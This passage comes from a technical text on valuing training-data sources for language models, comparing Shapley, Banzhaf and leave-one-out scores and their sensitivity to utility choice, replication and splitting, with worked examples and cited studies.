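Because the Shapley value is additive, separate parties can score the data for each of a model's uses and add the results, as Jia and colleagues note. Narahari interprets the related linearity axiom to mean that a player's expected payoff is the same before and after a coin toss that decides which game is played. A publisher could therefore agree to be scored on the expected mix of news and coding requests before anyone knows what users will ask for.

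Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call linearity a technical condition rather than a matter of fairness, partly because they say it assumes independent contributions. This confuses adding utilities with adding the sources' contributions. The axiom is about adding utilities, and it holds in the running example even though the sources there overlap and complement each other.

The Fair-Private score is an alternative to the Shapley value that gives up linearity but keeps efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. It averages what a source adds on its own and what it adds to all the other sources, then scales the scores so that they sum to the full utility. For n sources, this requires evaluating only about 2n coalitions. In one image-classification test with nine participants, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with an approximate Shapley ranking, against 0.68 for leave-one-out. In the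 running example it gives 3.6 to each archive and 4.8 to the code corpus, very close to the Shapley values.

Now suppose the code corpus improves and adds 2 more to every coalition it joins. The archives contribute what they did before, so their Shapley values stay at 3.67. But their Fair-Private scores fall to 3.5, because the scaling makes each source's score depend on how much the others improve. A publisher could reasonably call that drop unfair.

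*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the Shapley value is still unique if a condition called strong positivity replaces additivity. Under strong positivity, a source's score cannot fall if none of its marginal contributions fall. This is easier to defend as fair than a rule about adding games.

The royalty scheme loses additivity when it converts scores to shares separately for each output. Suppose one output has 10 points of utility, 9 from owner A and 1 from owner B, and a second output has 0.1 points, all from B. A has 89% of the total points, but if both users pay the same price, A receives only 45% of the owners' money, because the second output counts as much as the first.

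## The case that source scores are arbitrary and easy to game

The Shapley axioms apply only after someone has chosen the utility and listed the sources. Sceptics argue that someone can shift the scores a lot by changing either choice, that random variation in training shifts them further, and that the scores are often a poor guide to choosing data. Most of the sceptics' experiments score single examples in small classifiers, so the effects on whole sources in a frontier model may be larger or smaller. The arithmetic behind these effects applies at any scale, as the example of the two news archives and the code corpus shows.

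### Equally defensible utilities

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, looked for changes to the utility that leave the model trained on the full data unchanged. An analyst has to decide how to handle coalitions too small to train on, which scale to measure errors on, and how heavily to count a false alarm, and reasonable people could make each of these choices differently.

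A source's score depends on how the analyst values small coalitions. A single website cannot train a usable language model, so an analyst might give every one-source coalition the utility of an untrained model, which is 0. In the running example, this raises the code corpus's score from 4.67 to 6 and lowers each archive's from 3.67 to 3. Diehl and Wilson treated coalitions below a threshold as untrained and varied the threshold from zero to a tenth of the data. On a set of credit records, this could change the median record's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, so some analysts have probably made this choice without noticing.

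Shapley values depend on the scale used for utility because they average differences in utility. Language-model developers report either the loss or its exponential, called perplexity. Both rank models in the same order, but the same drop in loss produces a larger drop in perplexity when the model is poor. Suppose a similar change of scale turns the utilities 2 and 6 into 3 and 8, and leaves 0 and 12 as they are. The archives now score 4.17 each and the code corpus 3.67, so each news archive moves above code even though the ranking of coalitions hasn't changed. When Diehl and Wilson switched from the mean squared error to its square root in their regression tests, most examples' scores changed noticeably.

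The classification tests varied the weight of a false alarm from one to one and a half times that of a correct detection. Across all the datasets and weights, between 2% and 5% of examples would pass a filter that drops the lowest-scoring tenth under one utility but fail it under another.

Even the choice between two textbook performance measures can change which examples look valuable. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, trained logistic regressions on 100 examples from each of eight public datasets. They scored every example once by accuracy and once by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. They used the same sampled orders both times, so only the measure differed. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For Shapley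 values, the correlation was 0.95 on breast-cancer data, −0.19 on data about the Titanic's passengers and −0.47 on credit data, where examples ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other.

Whoever computes the scores can exploit the choice of utility. Most of the computation goes into training a model for each coalition, and evaluating those models under another utility takes little more. A developer could compute the scores under every defensible utility and publish the version that is best for its own data or a favoured partner's. Diehl and Wilson give algorithms for this search and show that it adds only modestly to the work of computing the scores once.

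Defenders can accept all this and still use the scores, because the parties to a contract can agree on the utility before anyone trains the models. Diehl and Wilson themselves suggest agreed procedures, records of how an analyst arrived at the utility, and regulatory standards. Agreeing in advance prevents a developer from choosing a utility after seeing the scores it produces. But data owners will still want a test that favors their own material, such as journalism for news publishers or code for code owners, so the choice of utility becomes part of the bargaining over price.

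The parties can also check how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each test. Because Shapley values are additive, a source's score under any weighted mix of two tests is the weighted average of its scores on each. Suppose source A scores 3 on a news test and 1 on a code test, while source B scores 1 and 2. A ranks above B as long as news has more than a third of the weight, so two parties who disagree about whether it should be 50% or 70% would still get the same ranking. Tamine and colleagues use this idea to build a robustness measure, which gives the average distance the weights can move before a chosen number of pairs swap places. The measure requires no further training, but it covers only the tests included in the mix.

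These choices affect leave-one-out much less. It never uses small coalitions, and a change of scale cannot alter its ranking because it ranks sources by the utility of the model trained without each one. In the rescaled example, the archives still score 0 and the code corpus still comes first, with a score of 4 instead of 6. The choice of test, however, affects leave-one-out as much as any other score.

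### Seed noise and the Banzhaf value

Seed noise affects Shapley values as well as leave-one-out scores, so a second round of scoring can put the sources in a different order.

The problem grows with the number of sources. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) treats sources as independent draws from one large population and assumes that utility changes smoothly with the mix of data. Under these assumptions, a source's Shapley value depends mainly on its size and on how usefully it differs from the rest. The value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n as the number of sources, n, grows. By the paper's formula, going from ten sources to a thousand makes the same source's score about 38 times smaller, but the noise in each training run does not shrink with it.

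Averaging over many coalitions reduces the noise in a source's score. If an analyst trains a model on every coalition of ten sources, and each utility has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, a leave-one-out score has noise of 1.41σ because it is the difference between two runs. A Shapley value has noise of only 0.19σ. But more than four fifths of its variance comes from three of the 1,023 models: those trained on all the sources, on all except the one being scored, and on that source alone. The Shapley formula gives these three far more weight than the rest, so most of the other runs do little to reduce the noise.

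Equal weights avoid this. The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure power in weighted voting, is the plain average of a source's marginal contributions:

β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

With ten sources, the noise in the Banzhaf value is 0.06σ in the same calculation. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, but not efficiency, so the scores need not sum to the model's utility. In the running example, the code corpus adds 2, 6, 6 and 6 to the four coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 5. Each archive adds 6, 0, 10 and 0, which gives 4. The three scores sum to 13, while the model's utility is 12.

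Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue is as robust in the worst case. They consider pairs of sources that the true utilities separate, on average, by at least τ at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the order of such a pair:

- Leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley value: τ(n − 1) / √A, where A is the sum of 1/(n−2 choose k) for k from 0 to n − 2
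- Banzhaf value: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)

For 20 sources, these come to τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf. The gap is smaller than it looks, because small errors across more than a million coalitions add up to a large total. If every utility is off by σ, the total error (the square root of the summed squares) is about 1,024σ. The Banzhaf ranking is therefore guaranteed to hold if each utility is off by less than about half of τ. The limit is about a hundredth of τ for the Shapley ranking and a thousandth for leave-one-out.

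In Wang and Jia's test on 20 images, Shapley rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.038, compared with 0.856 for Banzhaf rankings. That is a large improvement, but a stable ranking isn't necessarily right, since an alphabetical ranking would also never change. When they used the scores to find mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did best on six of 13 datasets, but the Shapley value was well ahead on two of the others, which covered fraud and wind.

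The Banzhaf value also protects only partly against the choice of utility. It gives tiny coalitions so little weight that Diehl and Wilson's threshold barely affected its rankings, but changes in scale and in the penalty for errors affected them about as much as they affected Shapley rankings. Tamine and colleagues found that accuracy and F1 mostly agreed under the Banzhaf value, with correlations of 0.94 on the Titanic data and 0.87 on the credit data. But on a dataset about computer processors, the correlation between accuracy and log-loss, the kind of measure language-model developers use, was −0.53 under the Banzhaf value, compared with 0.55 under the Shapley value.

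With a thousand sources, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 470 to 530 other sources, so the score measures what a source adds to a random half of the corpus. A language model can be trained on half a corpus, but not on one website. However, a developer who drops a source would still have the other 999, and the score doesn't measure what the source adds to those. A developer who wants to use the scores to divide a payment also has to rescale them first.

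### Paying for copies

Suppose N1's owner enters a second copy of its archive under another name, which does nothing to improve the model. There are now three interchangeable archives and each scores 2.33, so the owner's total rises from 3.67 to 4.67, while N2 falls from 3.67 to 2.33. The code corpus rises from 4.67 to 5 because it is now less likely to arrive before all the news archives. With ten copies in all, the owner would get 5.76 and N2 only 0.58.

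Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, gave a similar example and concluded that Shapley fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy freely. They added a requirement, called robustness to replication, that sellers gain no more than a small tolerance by copying their own data. According to *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), their method reduces a seller's Shapley value based on how similar its data is to other data in the market.

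Changing the weights given to coalitions can also make scores resist copying. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) classes the Banzhaf value as robust to replication and constructs a "Robust Shapley value" with reduced weights. As a rule of thumb, scores resist copying better if they give more weight to medium-sized and large coalitions, because a copy adds nothing when the original is already present, and in a large coalition it probably is. The Robust Shapley value keeps symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, but it cannot also be efficient because only the ordinary Shapley value meets all four axioms.

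The table gives the scores in the running example before and after N1's owner adds one copy. The similarity discount halves a source's score for each other source with nearly the same text; this rate is illustrative. The last two rows show the results of merging all the news into one source, which scores 8, and then dividing that score.

| Rule | N1's owner | N2 | Code corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
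| Shapley | 3.67 → 4.67 | 3.67 → 2.33 | 4.67 → 5 |
| Shapley with similarity discount | 1.83 → 1.17 | 1.83 → 0.58 | 4.67 → 5 |
| Banzhaf | 4 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 5 → 5.5 |
| Banzhaf, scaled to sum to 12 | 3.69 → 4.17 | 3.69 → 2.09 | 4.62 → 5.74 |
| Merged news, equal share per account | 4 → 5.33 | 4 → 2.67 | 4 → 4 |
| Merged news, equal share per owner | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |

The discount stops owners from gaining by copying, but it also halves the scores of two honest archives because they cover the same events, and it leaves 3.67 of the 12 points unassigned. The discount harms N2 more than the owner who made the copy, so publishers could use copying to attack a rival. Under the Banzhaf value, the owner gains nothing from the copy, but N2 still loses half its score. Owners gain from copying again once the scores are scaled to fit a budget.

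In 2021, Xu and colleagues proposed volume-based valuation, which scores a dataset by how much of the space of possible inputs it covers. An exact copy therefore adds no coverage. But the score does not depend on how well any model performs, so unusual but useless text could score well. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* adds that the method does not deal with paraphrases, or with owners who split their data without copying it.

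That paper proposes grouping near-copies into clusters, keeping one representative of each, and computing the scores over clusters. It tested this on a simulated market with eight providers, one of which duplicated data and spread it over several accounts. Under ordinary Shapley values, the cheating provider earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly. Clustering reduced this to 0.96 times. But when the provider split its data into parts that didn't overlap, nothing in the text linked the accounts, and it still earned about 1.6 times its honest total unless the evaluator knew who owned the accounts.

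Clustering also requires a similarity threshold. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 stopped the cheating, while thresholds of 0.95 and above let altered copies through. A threshold that is too low merges data from unrelated providers. In one simulation with a false-merge rate of 40% and equal shares for every account in a cluster, the cheating provider earned 2.46 times its honest total, more than it earned without clustering.

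Frontier developers already remove near-copies before training, so a second copy of N1 might never reach the model. Somebody would have to decide whether N1 or N2 gets credit for the remaining copy. False names are also harder to use in a licensing deal, where owners sign contracts, than in an anonymous market. Known owners can still cheat in other ways. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) deals with participants in joint training who exaggerate how much their data is worth.

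### One publisher or fifty sites

The same problem arises when nobody is cheating. A newspaper group may run fifty local sites, and an analyst could reasonably count them as one source or as fifty. Suppose N1 is such a group and all its sites carry the same stories. N1 scores 3.67 if it is counted as one source, and so does N2. Counting N1 as fifty sources raises its total to 5.96 and lowers N2's score to 0.12.

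Splitting can raise an owner's total score even if the sites have nothing in common. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* gives an example with two providers whose data is worth nothing apart and 1 together, so each scores 1/2. If one provider divides its data into two parts, both of which are necessary, each of the three sources scores 1/3 and that provider's total rises to 2/3. With fifty necessary parts, its total would be 50/51. The example proves that no rule can give every listed source its exact Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining by splitting.

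Few real sources are indispensable, but Lee and colleagues show that ordinary diminishing returns can also let an owner gain by splitting a source. Suppose any one document gives a utility of 6, any two give 9 and all three give 10. Publisher A has two documents and publisher B has one. If each publisher is one source, A scores 6.5 and B scores 3.5. If A enters its documents as separate sources, each document scores 3.33, so A's total rises to 6.67. The successive gains of 6, 3 and 1 fall by 3 and then by 2, so the returns diminish more and more slowly. Lee and colleagues prove that whenever the average learning curve has this shape and the documents come from the same distribution, an owner can expect to gain by splitting. They call deliberate splitting a shell company attack.

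One proposal is to score each document separately and give each owner the sum. A publisher then gets the same total whether it counts as one source or fifty, and other publishers' mergers do not affect it. This is provably the only rule with that property that also satisfies versions of the Shapley axioms for groups. The accompanying algorithm estimates a large group's score with a number of utility evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of documents. For a corpus of a billion documents, that still means more than a billion evaluations, each of which would normally require its own training run. The rule also assumes that the data is fixed, so an owner could still gain by adding copies of its documents.

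Counting by legal owner takes much less work because copyright law and contracts already identify the owners. A group with fifty sites would count once. The scores would still change when owners merge, as they did when one publisher bought both archives in the running example. A contract could freeze the list of sources for its duration, which would remove the incentive to reorganise, but the original list would still be arbitrary.

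### Choosing data by score

Even if everyone agreed on the utility and the sources, the scores might not help a developer choose data. In the rescaled version of the running example, the archives score 4.17 each and the code corpus scores 3.67. A developer that can afford only two sources and picks the two with the highest scores gets both archives, with a utility of 8, when one archive and the code corpus would have given 12.

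*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the scores alone cannot reveal when a developer has picked a poor combination of sources. In its example, a test set covers three topics equally and three clients contribute data. If each client covers a different topic, any two of them give a utility of 2/3. If clients 1 and 2 instead hold the same data on two topics and client 3 covers the remaining one, clients 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, but either of them with client 3 gives 1. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so the scores do not show whether it matters which two the developer picks.

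The example is an instance of a general theorem. Twenty sources can be combined in over a million ways, each with its own utility, but there are only 20 Shapley values, so very different games share the same scores. If the utility function could be anything, no method that uses only these scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss when choosing the better of two datasets. The theorem also holds for other semivalues, including leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

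Real utilities are not arbitrary, and Wang, Yang and colleagues identify conditions under which the highest Shapley scores pick the best data. One is that the data divides into good and bad examples, and replacing a bad one with a good one never makes any coalition worse. If there are k good examples, they have the k highest scores. Another is that the utility is an increasing function of a sum of fixed weights, one for each example. Other examples then affect an example's usefulness only through their total weight, for instance when gains level off as the total grows. Near-copies such as N1 and N2 break this condition.

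Their experiments match the theory. They compared the highest-scoring examples with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean datasets, the highest-scoring examples were about as good as the average random subset, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. After they flipped the labels of a large share of the examples, the highest-scoring ones matched or beat the best random subsets. This helps explain why early studies, which often tested the scores on data with deliberate errors, found them so effective.

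Later work has found a better way to use the scores. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failures to the use of one number for data that serves several purposes. Picking the highest totals favours examples that are all good at the same thing. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each test item and adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever most increases

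the sum, over all test items, of [ 1 − e^(−λx) ]

where x is the total score of the chosen examples on that item and λ sets how quickly further credit on the same item stops counting. Suppose each archive scores 2 on a news item and 0 on a code item, and the code corpus scores 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the first archive adds 0.86. The second would then add only 0.12, while the code corpus adds 0.63, so the method picks the code, although its total score is lower.

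The separate scores require no extra training, because a model's accuracy is the average of its results on the individual items. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, NASH beat both random selection and plain Shapley selection at every size they tried. The experiments included training classifiers on tabular data and fine-tuning two language models, BERT and the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. NASH also improved selection with the Banzhaf value, where plain ranking had performed close to random in some tests.

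Plain Shapley selection has also worked in some cases. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), it reached a target accuracy of 69.6% with as little as 10% of the data, while random selection did not reach the target consistently. The scores need not be exact to select data well. *Local Shapley* (2026) reports good selection even where its estimates correlated only moderately with the full Shapley values, because the estimates still identified the most useful examples.

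All these experiments involved choosing individual examples, either for small models or for fine-tuning. The closest evidence on whole sources comes from a training mix that Baniecki and colleagues built from domain scores, but those scores were not Shapley values.

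## Substitutes and complements: where leave-one-out goes wrong

If a source adds the same amount to every coalition, its leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value. The two usually differ when the amount depends on which other sources are present. The coefficients d(T) from the uniqueness proof give the size of the difference.

### Counting joint dividends

Game theorists call d(T) the dividend of group T. It is the part of the group's utility that does not come from any smaller group inside it. For example, N1 and C are worth 4 more together than the sum of their separate values, so their dividend is 4. A coalition's utility is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, including the coalition itself.

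Taking source i out of the full set destroys every group that contains i and leaves the other groups intact. This gives the leave-one-out formula below, next to the Shapley formula already derived:

LOO(i) = the sum of d(T), over all groups T that contain i

φ(i) = the sum of d(T)/|T|, over the same groups

Leave-one-out credits every member of a group with the whole dividend, while the Shapley value divides the dividend equally among them. In the running example, N1 and C get:

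| Group T | d(T) | N1, leave-one-out | N1, Shapley | C, leave-one-out | C, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | | |
| C | 2 | | | 2 | 2 |
| N1, N2 | −6 | −6 | −3 | | |
| N1, C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| N2, C | 4 | | | 4 | 2 |
| N1, N2, C | −4 | −4 | −1.33 | −4 | −1.33 |
| Score | | 0 | 3.67 | 6 | 4.67 |

Leave-one-out subtracts the full 6 from N1's score for its overlap with N2, then subtracts the same 6 from N2's score. This double subtraction is the main reason the scores add up to only 6 for a model with a utility of 12.

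Now suppose N2's owner withdraws. Only three dividends remain: 6 for N1, 2 for C and 4 for the pair. Leave-one-out scores N1 at 10 and C at 6, which adds up to 16 because it counts the 4 twice. The Shapley values are 8 and 4. N1's leave-one-out score has risen from 0 to 10 although its text hasn't changed. If pay depended on leave-one-out scores, someone who owned both archives would earn nothing by supplying both but a lot by withholding one. Shapley payments also reward withholding here, but they only raise the owner's total from 7.33 to 8.

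The direction of the error is predictable when a source has only substitutes or only complements. If the source never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, its contribution is smallest when it joins all the others, so its leave-one-out score cannot exceed its Shapley value. If it never adds less to the larger coalition, its leave-one-out score cannot be lower than its Shapley value. A real corpus probably contains both substitutes and complements, and their effects can cancel. For example, a source worth 5 alone, with a dividend of −4 with one neighbour and 4 with another, scores 5 by either method. Equal scores therefore don't prove that a source is independent of the rest.

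The error can also change the ranking. If a fourth source added 1 to the value of every coalition it joined, it would score 1 by both methods. Leave-one-out would rank it above both news archives, and the Shapley value would rank it below them.

A developer can check a suspected pair, A and B, with one more training run than leave-one-out already needs:

interaction = v(D) − v(D without A) − v(D without B) + v(D without both)

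This equals the sum of the dividends of all groups that contain both sources. For N1 and N2 it is 12 − 12 − 12 + 2 = −10, and the negative value shows that they overlap. For N1 and C it is 12 − 12 − 6 + 6 = 0, because N2 still complements C when N1 is removed. The test is noisier than a single leave-one-out score, with a standard deviation of 2σ instead of 1.41σ. A thousand sources form 499,500 pairs, so the developer would also have to choose which to check.

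### Many suppliers of the same material

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, calculate the scores for a group of interchangeable items, which they call a mode. One item from the mode gives the model the mode's full value, ρ, and a second adds nothing. If the mode has m items, where m is at least 2, removing one loses no value, so every item's leave-one-out score is 0. When items are added in random order, each has a 1/m chance of being the first from its mode, so its Shapley value is ρ/m.

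The dividends give the same answer. With three items, each single item has a dividend of ρ, each pair has −ρ, and the trio has ρ. Leave-one-out gives an item ρ − 2ρ + ρ = 0, while the Shapley value gives it ρ − ρ + ρ/3 = ρ/3.

A source can have a low Shapley value even if its subject is important. If twenty archives all cover the same news, worth 6 in total, they split that value and each scores 0.3, while the only supplier of a minor subject worth 1 scores 1.

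Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, illustrate the same effect with a classifier that labels a point by a vote among its five nearest training examples. In their small example, only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out scores. After they duplicated every point, all the leave-one-out scores were zero, while most of the nonzero Shapley values stayed nonzero. But the Shapley value also gave credit to randomly labelled points. When the researchers added some in a distant corner, the original points' total Shapley value dropped by more than 25%. They attribute this to the heavy weight the Shapley value puts on extreme coalitions. In a very small coalition, even a distant point can decide the vote.

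Bai and Zhi's main result is about the limits of any fixed score. Suppose a large pool contains ten modes of equal size and worth, and a developer can choose ten items. The Shapley value is the same for every item, and so is the leave-one-out score. Picking the highest-scoring items by either score therefore amounts to picking at random, which on average covers 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, of the ten modes. A method that recalculates what each item would add after every choice covers all ten.

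In one simulation with ten classes, the ten items with the highest estimated Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average, and a classifier trained on them was 61.5% accurate. Choosing ten items at random gave 60.1% accuracy, and choosing them by leave-one-out gave 26.3%. A greedy method that favours variety covered 9.7 classes and reached 89.5%. With 50 items, the gap narrowed to 92.4% for the Shapley selection and 94.2% for the greedy method.

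The theorem applies only when the modes are the same size. If nine modes have one item each, a tenth has 91, and all ten are worth the same, both scores rank the nine unique items first. A developer choosing nine items then gets nine modes. Choosing for variety alone also works poorly when some of the data is bad. After the researchers corrupted 30% of an image collection, 97% of the examples the greedy method chose were corrupted. These results are about single examples, mostly images. Whole sources usually span many subjects, so two of them are rarely this interchangeable.

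### Sixteen taxi companies

Andrés Azcoitia, Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2020), in *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data*, compared leave-one-out and Shapley scores for whole sources. The players were the 15 main Chicago taxi companies and a hypothetical 16th that combined the rides of all the rest. For each coalition, they pooled the members' 2019 ride logs and fitted SARIMA, a statistical forecasting model, with hourly, daily and weekly cycles. They then used the model to forecast taxi demand for a later period.

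The utility was the cosine similarity between the forecast and the actual demand of all companies together. Cosine similarity measures how closely the shapes of two curves match, regardless of their overall height. A company with few rides can therefore score well if its busy hours match everyone else's.

For the city as a whole, the companies were almost perfect substitutes. The pooled data gave 98.3% accuracy, every company alone reached more than 96%, and three did slightly better alone than the pooled data did. This is close to a single mode with 16 items, so each company's Shapley value would be about 6 and its leave-one-out score about 0.

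Forecasts for single districts gave the companies more reason to cooperate. In 26 of Chicago's 77 districts, pooling improved on a company's own forecast by an average of at least 20 percentage points. The researchers calculated exact Shapley values in these 26, which takes 65,535 non-empty coalitions per district. That is feasible for a forecasting model of this kind but not for a language model. These are some of the scores, in percentage points of accuracy:

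| District | Company | Share of rides | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 49.2% | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 13 | 12 | 3.2% | 9.4 | −0.1 |
| 15 | 6 | 37.9% | 16.4 | −1.2 |
| 15 | 13 | 18.1% | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 6 | 56.2% | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| 17 | 14 | 27.6% | 17.2 | 0.0 |

Leave-one-out scores explained only 38% of the variation in Shapley values (R² = 0.38). In district 13, the Shapley values of all 16 companies added up to about 76.6, while the leave-one-out scores added up to 3.5. Data volume also predicted Shapley values poorly. Small companies tended to have higher Shapley values than their share of rides would suggest, and large ones lower. In district 15, company 1 supplied 2.5% of the rides and got 14% of the total Shapley value. The relationship between volume and Shapley value was also weak in New York.

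The researchers conclude that leave-one-out is inaccurate, but disagreement with the Shapley value is an error only if the Shapley value is the right standard. For a buyer who already had the other 15 companies' data, company 14's score of 0.0 in district 17 was correct, because its rides didn't improve the forecast. The researchers also report that in every district where they measured the benefit of cooperation, at least one company's own forecast came very close to the whole pool's. A buyer who knew which company that was could have bought only its dataset and would have had nothing to divide among the companies.

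Leave-one-out scores fail at dividing a payment, whether or not one accepts the Shapley axioms. In district 15 they add up to −1.3, for a forecast that was about 77.5% accurate. Scaling them to a positive total would reverse every sign, so the company whose data did the most harm at the margin would be paid the most. The scores are also an unsafe guide to removing several companies' data at once. Nine companies in that district, which together had 77% of the rides, had negative scores. Dropping any one of them would have improved the forecast slightly, but dropping all nine would have left only 23% of the rides.

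None of these figures carries over to a frontier model. The taxi companies all sampled the same demand curve, whereas an archive may contain facts that appear nowhere else.

### Overlapping web sources

Web sources overlap heavily. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open 65-billion-parameter language model, mentions articles that users repost on several sites, page templates that appear millions of times, and pages that Common Crawl collected more than once.

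*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) applied leave-one-out to large groups of websites, using 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus. Removing every site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025 shortened the corpus by 8% and changed the average score on ten benchmarks from 42.5 to 42.8. Also removing 1,158 news publishers cut about another 4% of the tokens and gave an average of 42.6.

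These differences are too small to interpret. One benchmark, Winogrande, rose by 5.3 points after the first removal, and without that benchmark the average would have fallen by 0.3. The researchers think news mattered so little because other sites republish it. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a *New York Times* page. After the opted-out sites were removed, 0.267% still did.

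Republication is a plausible explanation, but a useless source would also get a leave-one-out score near zero. Telling the two apart would require training models on coalitions that lack the substitutes too. More specific tests did show some losses. The model's score on factual questions about *New York Times* articles fell from 28.9% to 27.5% when the opted-out sites were missing. Medical sites also seem harder to replace. When the researchers added them back late in a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, although a shorter run showed no such gain.

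Two corpora built from the same crawl can differ a lot. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on educational tests, while one trained on DCLM, another filtered version of Common Crawl, did better on commonsense tests. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on most of these tests. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) combined the output of several programs that extract text from web pages. Even after a second round of removing near-copies, the combined corpus had up to 58% more tokens than DCLM's own. This suggests that these corpora are only partial substitutes, although token counts don't measure how valuable the text is to a model.

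The Norwegian project's results give the value of every coalition in a small game. De la Rosa and colleagues took the model they had trained without publishers' books and newspapers and trained it for another 10,000 steps on different collections. Nonfiction books improved its average performance by 3.22%, newspapers by 6.37%, and both together by 6.52%. The dividend of the pair is 6.52 − 3.22 − 6.37 = −3.07, so the two look like strong substitutes. Leave-one-out gives 0.15 to the books and 3.30 to the newspapers, which together make up little more than half of the total. The Shapley values are about 1.7 for the books and 4.8 for the newspapers.

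But the starting model had no extra training, so part of each gain may come from the additional steps. If another 10,000 steps on the old data would have improved the starting model by 1%, the dividend would be −2.07, and if they would have improved it by 3.07%, there would be no overlap. This doesn't affect leave-one-out, which doesn't use the starting model, but both Shapley values would fall by half the improvement from the extra steps. The combined run also had no more steps than the others, so it spent fewer on each collection. A score of 0.15 could also easily be noise from the random seed.

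The same project found signs that the protected material overlapped with data nobody could inspect. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which others had already trained mainly on English text, adding all the protected material made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral's training data may have included similar text, or that more data of any kind brings diminishing returns.

### Code and mathematics

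Code is the usual example of a complement, because many researchers have reported that training on it improves reasoning. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) looked for such effects in 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. It fitted a formula that predicts benchmark performance from a model's size, its number of training tokens and its mix of eight domains. The formula includes a term for each pair of domains, which acts like bonus tokens that appear only when both are present. The largest bonuses were for code with science and code with mathematics, while mathematics and books interfered with each other.

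The evidence for these pairs is thin. Adding the pair terms raised the formula's median R² on held-out models only from 0.906 to 0.912. The researchers also trained new models, of 30 and 150 million parameters, on mixes the formula predicted to be good or bad, and the good mixes did better on all three target tests. But they chose those mixes using the effects of single domains, so the runs did not test the pairs. The researchers also acknowledge that the 52 models were not a controlled experiment.

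Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* that code can hurt mathematical reasoning. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without its standalone program code, replacing the removed code with tokens from the other domains. The model with code scored 14.38% lower on average across mathematics benchmarks. It did much worse on hard problems and about the same on the easier GSM8K. Mathematical text raised scores on the competitive programming test CodeForces by 37.11% but lowered them by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about code.

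These leave-one-out scores come from a refilled run, so code's negative score on mathematics is relative to the replacement text. It does not show that code and mathematical text are substitutes. To measure that interaction, the researchers would also have needed a model trained with both domains removed, as in the four-run test above.

The definition of code also matters. Zhao and colleagues kept text that mixes code with explanations in both versions of the corpus, and they suggest that this text may account for some of the benefits that earlier studies attributed to code. If so, a site of worked programming answers and a repository of bare programs could have quite different dividends with the same mathematics archive.

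The studies' results also conflict on particular tests. Hamidieh and colleagues estimate that mathematical data helps on the programming test MBPP, while Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered the score by 6.12%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared mixes with 25%, 35% and 45% code and found that a larger share of code was associated with lower scores on physical commonsense tests and higher scores on social ones. It warns that such findings may not hold for larger models. Two sources can evidently be complements under one utility and substitutes under another, so a developer can't assume that a published interaction between code and mathematics applies to its own corpus.

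### Which score for which decision

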